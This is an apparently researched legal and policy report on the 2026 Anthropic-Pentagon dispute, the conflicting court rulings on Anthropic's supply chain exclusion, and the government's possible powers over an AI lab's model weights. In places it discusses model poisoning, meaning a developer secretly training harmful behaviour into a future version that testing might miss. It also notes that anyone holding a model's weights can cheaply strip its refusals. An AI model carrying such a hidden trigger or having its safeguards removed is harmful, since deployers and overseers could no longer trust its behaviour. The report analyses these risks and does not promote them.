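OpenAI added the wording on purchased data on March 2, three days after Trump's order. The wording addresses the example Amodei had used to explain why existing law was inadequate. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI thus obtained something close to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance, although the word "intentional" could exempt data about Americans that officials collect while looking for something else.

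The OpenAI contract's protection on weapons is weaker. The restriction applies only where existing rules require human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the standards in force at signing. But the published text gives a date only for a 2023 directive, in a sentence about testing. In June, Trump told Hegseth to submit a new version of that directive within 90 days.

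OpenAI relies partly on engineering to fill the gap. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That argument holds for a drone that loses its connection, but a weapon with a reliable link could in principle take instructions from a remote model. OpenAI's filters and staff would then have to detect that use and stop it.

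These filters are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic. Michael feared that a guardrail might trigger a refusal mid-fight. Yet OpenAI kept the right to run and update its own filters during deployment, giving it a more active technical role than Anthropic had. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept technical limits from a supplier that agreed to the "all lawful uses" principle. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called that wording highly unusual, but accepting it soon became a condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

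Michael said in March that he wanted to give every AI company "the same exact terms". Elon Musk's xAI had already joined the classified work, and Michael was trying to bring in Google. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies covering its classified networks. MeriTalk listed them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael said, "The whole industry agrees, except for one." DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) could not establish whether all eight were yet authorised to operate on the classified networks.

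### The government's continued interest in Mythos

The government kept working with Anthropic on another model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On April 7 the company announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity, having already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. News reports around that time said that NASA had begun to deploy the model, as had the NSA, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

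Michael tried to keep Mythos separate from the dispute and said that Anthropic would not be a vendor to his department. An official could consistently want the best available tool for finding software flaws and still distrust its maker in weapons systems. The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage what it supplied, because a sabotaged security tool could do great damage.

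On June 5 Trump signed a national security memorandum telling agencies to terminate contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, but allowing limited waivers for pressing needs. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) connected the waiver to the NSA's use of Mythos. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said there was "absolutely no question" that the policy came from the Anthropic dispute.

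Trump did not require other agencies to adopt the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term or order them to treat companies that refused it as supply chain risks, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said officials would still have to put the policy into individual contracts.

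### Removing Claude

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. American forces used it in the attack on Iran on the weekend after Trump's order, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the tools in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

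The deadline was pushed back twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. A March memorandum from the department's chief information officer allowed 180 days, until September 2, and a nearly identical one dated April 2 restarted the count, which extended the deadline to September 29. The April version no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Lin had issued her injunction a week earlier and it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

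Michael said in June that about two-thirds of the transition was complete, and on September 10 he put the figure for classified work at about 90%. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, had switched months earlier. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

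He was defending his own decision, and others in government were less pleased. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said Claude could do at home in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil's missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, more than its models. Neither remark is a fair comparison of the models.

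In October Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that they had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to sources cited in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's report, Claude had remained in use until the start of that month, including for operations against Iran. A former defence official said that removing software deeply embedded in military systems would be "painful". The removal took about seven months, and the Pentagon continued to rely on Anthropic in wartime during that period, despite having formally labelled the company a danger to its systems.

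## Why two courts disagreed about Anthropic's exclusion

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under both section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code and section 4713 of Title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary district court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a section 4713 exclusion, and that the company must file within 60 days of receiving notice. Anthropic therefore had to file two cases to challenge both.

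Anthropic won the California case before Judge Lin on August 27 and lost the Washington case two to one on September 25. The cases involved two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, so each court could be right about its own statute. But the judges also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements.

### The two statutes

Section 3252 dates from a defence act for 2011, when Congress feared that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The department's instructions the following year described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 Act uses broader language. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it "rarely used".

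| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Steps required | Consult officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Consider less intrusive measures, and warn the company first except in urgent cases |
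| Reach | National security systems and technology bought for them | The Pentagon's information systems, including what contractors build into them |
| Where to challenge it | A district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Section 3252 does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its Pentagon work, so a shipbuilder could use Claude for its own payroll. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic that was unrelated to their Pentagon work.

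Neither law gave Anthropic a hearing before the exclusion took effect. According to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), the company received notice of both designations on March 4 but did not receive the formal determination under section 4713 until March 19.

### Opposite results by April

Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26 blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans while she considered the case. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency order suspending her injunction.

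Anthropic had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. It pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. On April 8 the court refused but agreed to speed up the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

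The April order was not a final ruling on the law, and one of the three judges who issued it, Karen Henderson, later sided with Anthropic. But in practice it let the Pentagon keep removing Claude under one statute even though Lin had stopped it from doing so under the other.

### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

The Pentagon's case originally depended on the claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, explained in a declaration why this was impossible. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. After that, the company cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what military staff type into it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

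Anthropic also has to train a replacement model to change Claude, because it cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the replacement before the department approves it.

The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and its argument changed during the case. On March 17 Michael told Lin's court that the company was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. By the time Lin ruled, government lawyers had written that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". According to Lin's court, they also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose internal workings are hard to inspect.

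The remaining fear was model poisoning, in which Anthropic would secretly train harmful behaviour into a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version on the kinds of task planned for it, and decides when to install it. This answers the claim of an emergency well but the technical worry less well, because a test shows only how a model responds to the prompts that testers try. Testers could miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

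The government had submitted no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and inadequate tests would be as much a problem for OpenAI's or Google's models. Michael had also described an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any tampering. Officials' distrust of Anthropic was the only remaining reason to single it out.

### Lin on speech and motive

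To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its statements, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect.

The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been discussing how far the government should use advanced AI for surveillance and weapons, which she considered a matter of great public concern. She noted that the Supreme Court had said the same of a union's bargaining with a state over employees' benefits.

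Lin relied mainly on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and he and Trump announced the punishment one day after Amodei published his refusal. Lin also cited the complaint about the press in Michael's memorandum.

Lin also relied on the officials' accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military. The private emails had been polite, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so she took the phrase to mean public pressure. That inference is debatable, because Trump had complained in his post that Anthropic was trying to force the Pentagon "to obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like an objection to the contract.

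The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and nobody had recorded any supply chain concern until the argument became public. Government lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger, so the refusal could not fully explain the designation.

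Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's, because an agency needs suppliers it can work with. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because barring Anthropic from every agency and from contractors' private business went far beyond a customer's choice of supplier. She said Anthropic would win even under the lenient test. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

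### Missing process and the meaning of "adversary"

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to hear from a company before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for contracts. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. Lin found no emergency, and the six months Hegseth had allowed for the transition suggests there was none. An earlier hearing might also have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it could not access deployed models.

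Lin cited a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The court held that the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified evidence to Hesai Technology and let the company respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less procedural protection.

Lin then turned to section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read this to mean "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. She reasoned that the statute would place no real limit on the secretary if stubbornness or awkward questions made a supplier an adversary.

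Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He declared that nothing less intrusive was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. He sent identical letters to six congressional committees, and none included the explanation the law called for.

The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office this work, but he did not say the department had amended the rule. He dated the assessment March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that officials had probably written the justification to fit a decision already made.

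The government barely defended Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic outside their military work. Its lawyers argued that the court should not read his post literally because he had no power to issue such an order, but they had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Lin treated the ban as a real order, partly because the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving no more work to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic.

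Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin said it had only mentioned the relevant procurement laws in passing.

### What the Pentagon could still do

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and granted a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the bans. She refused to delay it for even seven days, because the government had been under her preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

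The Pentagon could choose another supplier, decline to install new versions of Claude, and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Lin objected to officials also punishing the company.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, thought this undervalued the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argued that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That is a fair reason to replace Anthropic, and Lin allowed the government to do so. The government answered that replacing Anthropic as a direct supplier would still leave Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin replied that Michael had not raised this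 problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already addressed risky subcontractors.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority

The front pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) list 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians.

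At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, both Trump appointees, had seemed unpersuaded. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Katsas's majority opinion, which Rao joined, depended on how it read the verbs in section 4713. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this test, Anthropic could present a supply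 chain risk because it shapes Claude through training and restricts what customers may do with it, even if its intentions were, in Katsas's word, "noble".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic has no kill switch for Claude and influences it through training, not by remote control. But the judges reasoned that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each trained by Anthropic.

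Katsas also said that courts owe the government "more deference" on national security, so Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. The majority thought a narrower inquiry would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid warning it in advance. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, and Hegseth had still refused to reconsider on June 3, after Anthropic replied. The majority also held that a hearing after the exclusion satisfied the Constitution because the Pentagon needed to act quickly.

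This reasoning disadvantages a company in Anthropic's position. By June, Hegseth had already announced that his decision was "final", and reversing it would have meant admitting a public mistake. A refusal under those conditions is weak evidence of what he would have decided in February with better information.

Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but the majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

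### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, argued that the 2018 Act did not cover Anthropic. The Clearinghouse's case summary incorrectly states that she argued it did.

In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the specific words before it. Henderson therefore read "manipulate" to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the law's history showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors", and that it had not meant to penalise "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

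She also said that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority has one good textual point. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted to cover more people. An unreliable component can also endanger soldiers whether or not its maker is malicious. But the new wording broadens who can pose a risk without settling what they must do to pose one. Under Henderson's reading, the statute can cover an American company if it is secretly tampering with its product.

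The majority's definition of "manipulate" is also so broad that it covers almost every AI developer. Every developer trains its models, and every major one makes them refuse some requests. OpenAI, which kept control of its safety filters under its Pentagon contract, would fit the definition too. On this reading, a supplier's main protection is the secretary's judgment, which the majority reviewed with deference.

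### Disagreements about law and about facts

The clearest difference between the two results is that the courts applied different laws, so the rulings do not conflict on this point. Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. An honest but inflexible supplier can fall outside that definition and still be covered by the law the D.C. Circuit applied. Katsas and Henderson, however, disagreed about the definition in the same statute.

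The courts conflict on process. Lin would excuse a missing step only if it clearly had no effect on the decision, while the majority asked Anthropic to show that the omission had hurt the company. They also disagreed about whether the Pentagon faced an emergency. That is partly a factual question, but the majority deferred more to the government, which made the government's answer easier to accept.

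Neither court found that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, but they disagreed about how much future versions mattered. Lin thought the Pentagon could protect itself by testing a new model or declining to install it. The majority thought a military that needed regular updates would still depend on Anthropic. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them requires judging how much dependence on a supplier the Pentagon should have to tolerate.

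The courts' sharpest factual disagreement was about motive, although they were reviewing somewhat different conduct. Lin considered Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation together, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713. An official could refuse to depend on a supplier because of its contract terms and also want to punish it for embarrassing him.

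The two courts also described Anthropic's speech differently. The majority contrasted the contract refusal with the company's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", while Lin focused on Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands. It is much easier to believe that officials ignored Anthropic's general views on regulation, which they had known about for years, than a public refusal made the day before they acted.

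Henderson's dissent does not resolve this. CCIA notes that the dissent dealt only with what "supply chain risk" means. Under her reading, Anthropic would win without any finding about why Hegseth acted.

### The pending appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Two days later, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress itself had described the threats it had in mind.

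A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a rehearing, and most petitions for one fail. Anthropic's chances may be better than usual. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how often the court left similar rulings alone. If the petition fails, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

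The government's Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only Lin's preliminary injunction from March. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the government would also have to appeal the August ruling to restore the measures Lin struck down.

As of December 5, 2026, the section 4713 exclusion remains in force, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and what contractors build for them. A decision to rehear the case would not lift the exclusion unless the court also suspended it, which it refused to do in April. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies may buy Claude again, and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

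## Which defences would protect an AI lab's models and weights

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought only over terms of use. A government could demand much more, for example by ordering an AI lab to hand over a copy of its weights. A defence that works against one demand may be useless against another.

| Demand | Most likely US power | Has the government used it this way? | Best defence | Penalty for refusing |
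|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Stored Communications Act warrant | Yes | Keep little data, and ask a judge to narrow the warrant | Contempt fines |
| Use without the lab's restrictions | Contract pressure, backed by the threat of a Defense Production Act order | Pressure, yes. An order, no | Decline the contract, and sue over any retaliation | Lost business and exclusion; under an order, up to a year in prison |
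| A retrained model without refusals | Defense Production Act order | No known case | The lab does not sell such a product | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison, plus contempt fines if a judge steps in |
| A copy of the weights | Defense Production Act order or information demand | No known case | No statute clearly authorises it | The same |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs filters that detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Removing the policy takes no engineering, but Anthropic's staff would have to undo part of the training to produce a model without refusals. Officials with a copy of the weights could remove the refusals themselves. Outside researchers have repeatedly done this to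 models with public weights, at little cost.

A lab is least likely to succeed in refusing a warrant for conversations. Chatbots normally process prompts in readable form on servers the lab controls, so the lab cannot say it is unable to read them, as Apple could about Farook's phone. Its best protection is to delete conversations quickly, before any demand arrives. Courts have much less experience with the other demands, and the government could invoke the Defense Production Act for each of them.

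### Priority orders and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its surviving parts let the president direct orders (Title I), finance production (Title III) and collect information (Title VII). The administration used the financing power heavily in 2026. In October, for example, it put $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A company can turn down a subsidy, so a lab has more to fear from Titles I and VII.

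The basic tool of Title I is the rated order, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* defines as a contract, subcontract or purchase order supporting an approved government programme. Orders marked DX go ahead of orders marked DO, and both go ahead of ordinary work, according to the chip maker SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025). If a lab has promised all its computing capacity to commercial customers and then receives a DO order from the Pentagon, it must serve the Pentagon first and make some customers wait. If a DX order arrives the next day, the DO order may have to wait too. The Commerce Department's rules generally give a company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order.

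An order of this kind gets the government the same model as everyone else, but sooner. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called this use of the Act well established, including for software.

Title I's wording goes further. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept an order. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence needs. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used it since.

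Nobody has used either power to remove a maker's restrictions from an AI model. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the steps the Pentagon was considering unprecedented. Lawfare reported that Hegseth had apparently dropped the idea by February 27 in favour of the supply chain designation.

Title I has two limits that a lab might cite. The president may not control a material's general distribution in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and that meeting military needs would otherwise seriously disrupt civilian supply. This limit probably would not block a demand for a single copy of a model, because the demand would not affect the lab's commercial sales. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so an order that binds the lab cannot stop an engineer from resigning. That could matter a great deal if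 the order requires months of skilled work.

### A product the lab does not sell

Lawyers disagree about whether Title I can make a company supply something outside its normal business. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules partly support Baker, because they let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

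The exception weakens that protection, because the government that wants the product can also direct the company to accept the order. But the department can direct only what the statute allows, so a court would still have to decide what Congress meant. Judges have recently been sceptical when officials claim vast economic powers under ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court used that reasoning to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

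The dispute matters least when the government only wants the lab's contractual restrictions removed. The government's lawyers could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein quotes, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. Anthropic would also find it hard to argue that its terms are a fixed part of the product, because it had already given the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers.

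A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's one textual argument is that the Defense Production Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. The government would also have a firmer basis than the FBI had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act explicitly grants a power to compel, while the All Writs Act only supports powers that courts already have. Even so, a judge may hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its own design.

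Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its usage restrictions, which would not necessarily involve any retraining. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture, a description that goes further than the known facts.

The weights are harder to classify. The Act's definition of "materials" covers products and the technical information needed to use them, and the government could classify the weights as either. A lab that sells only online access could say that it has never supplied its weights to anyone. Anthropic would have more difficulty saying this, because it gives finished models to the Pentagon or its contractors to run on systems Anthropic cannot reach. A lab could also point out that allocation is a way to divide scarce goods, and that weights,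 unlike computing power, can be copied without leaving anyone with less.

### Information demands and penalties

Title VII gives the president a separate power to subpoena records, require reports and inspect property. In 2023 President Biden used it to issue an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their safety tests and how they protected their weights. The order did not require them to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

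Officials might argue that weights are records too, but the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets them demand only information needed to administer or enforce the Act. They must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. A lab could reasonably say that officials who want to run its model are acquiring a product rather than studying an industry.

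If that argument failed, the statute's other safeguards would be of little use. A company can keep its original records on its own premises if it gives the government a certified copy. This helps a factory that needs its ledgers, but it does not protect weights, because a copy is all the government wants. The statute also restricts the publication of confidential information, but it does not expressly bar officials from using it themselves.

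Anyone who wilfully disobeys an information demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Title I's own penalty clause sets the same maximum. At its March 2026 sales rate, Anthropic took in $10,000 about every 17 seconds. General sentencing law can raise a company's fine, but prison is likely to worry executives more. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction, and a lab that disobeys it risks contempt fines, which the Act does not cap.

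### Powers due to expire on December 11

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. In December 2025, Congress extended the temporary provisions from January 30, 2026 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A stopgap funding law then moved the expiry date to December 11. That date appears in an August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill kept the extension. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House passed it 370–48, and President Trump signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers were therefore in force on December 5, 2026, and due to expire six days later.

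If the Act lapsed, the government could still prosecute a lab for offences committed before the expiry date. Under its own wording, the information power lasts two years longer than the rest of the Act, but the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the provisions exempt from expiry, so a lab could contest the extension. A similar power in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4818*, part of the law on the defence industrial base, has no expiry date.

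Congress may also narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 but confine priority orders to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. It would restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and often leave them in place for years.

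Neither the 2026 memorandums on AI contracts nor the June order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models gives the government a general right to take a model.

### Seizure and trade secrets

A president who found no suitable statute might try to take the weights on his own authority. President Truman did something similar on April 8, 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and neither had authorised the seizure.

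Judges now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He thought the president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize businesses to settle labour disputes.

A lab could make a similar argument about the Defense Production Act. Its original Title II let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023) records the power's formal repeal in 2009. Congress is unlikely to have removed an explicit power to take property while leaving the same power implied by the word "allocate".

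The government could reply that it still has other seizure powers. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, and refusal can bring up to three years in prison. But Congress wrote the law with factories in mind, and it covers "articles or materials", so a lab could dispute whether it extends to a computer file.

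*Youngstown* only prevents a seizure that the law does not authorise. If a court found that a statute authorised the seizure, the lab would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) applied that rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications.

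The Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property and that Monsanto might be owed compensation for data it had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because by then the company knew how the agency could use the data. A lab should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before it lets government testers handle a model.

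Monsanto also asked the courts to stop the agency, but the justices refused because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Money is a poor substitute for control if a lab objects to what the government might do with its model.

The payment might also be smaller than the lab expects. Bloomberg Law valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, but the company would keep its own copy of the weights and could go on selling access. A judge might therefore award something closer to a licence fee, unless the government leaked the weights or gave them to a competitor.

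### How the earlier defences would fare

Apple's strongest protection was that it could not read what was on a locked phone. A lab cannot claim the same about its own weights, because it has to load them onto chips to serve customers. It could split the decryption key among several executives so that no one person could release the model, but a judge could order all of them to cooperate, much as a court ordered Lavabit to hand over the encryption keys it held.

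The strength of the burden argument depends on what the government demands. Retraining a large model can occupy specialised staff and expensive chips for weeks, and the lab would then have to test a version it considers unsafe. Copying a model takes far less work. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes, and a ten-gigabit connection can transfer it in about 27 minutes. A lab could not plausibly object to the labour of copying, but it could still cite damage to its security and reputation, as Apple did in Brooklyn.

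The compelled-speech defence is also stronger against an order to retrain a model than against an order to hand over its weights. A lab can argue that training involves choices about what a model should express, and that an order to remove refusals forces the lab to create speech it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that some decisions by online platforms about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. A lab cannot make the same argument about copying a file. Officials who demand the weights therefore avoid the best objections to a retraining order, even though they could then retrain the model themselves.

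Storing the weights abroad would do little to protect them, because the Marc Rich ruling covers a company's own records wherever it keeps them. A foreign data centre would also let the host country make its own demand. To get the protection Telegram had against Russia, an American lab would have to move its researchers and large computing facilities out of the United States.

Publicity helped Apple in 2016 and Anthropic in 2026, but both companies were free to discuss the government's demands. An order under the Defense Production Act is not automatically secret, but the government could classify it and deliver it to staff with security clearances, who can go to prison for revealing it. A lab that obtains clearances to win military work therefore makes it easier for the government to issue secret demands.

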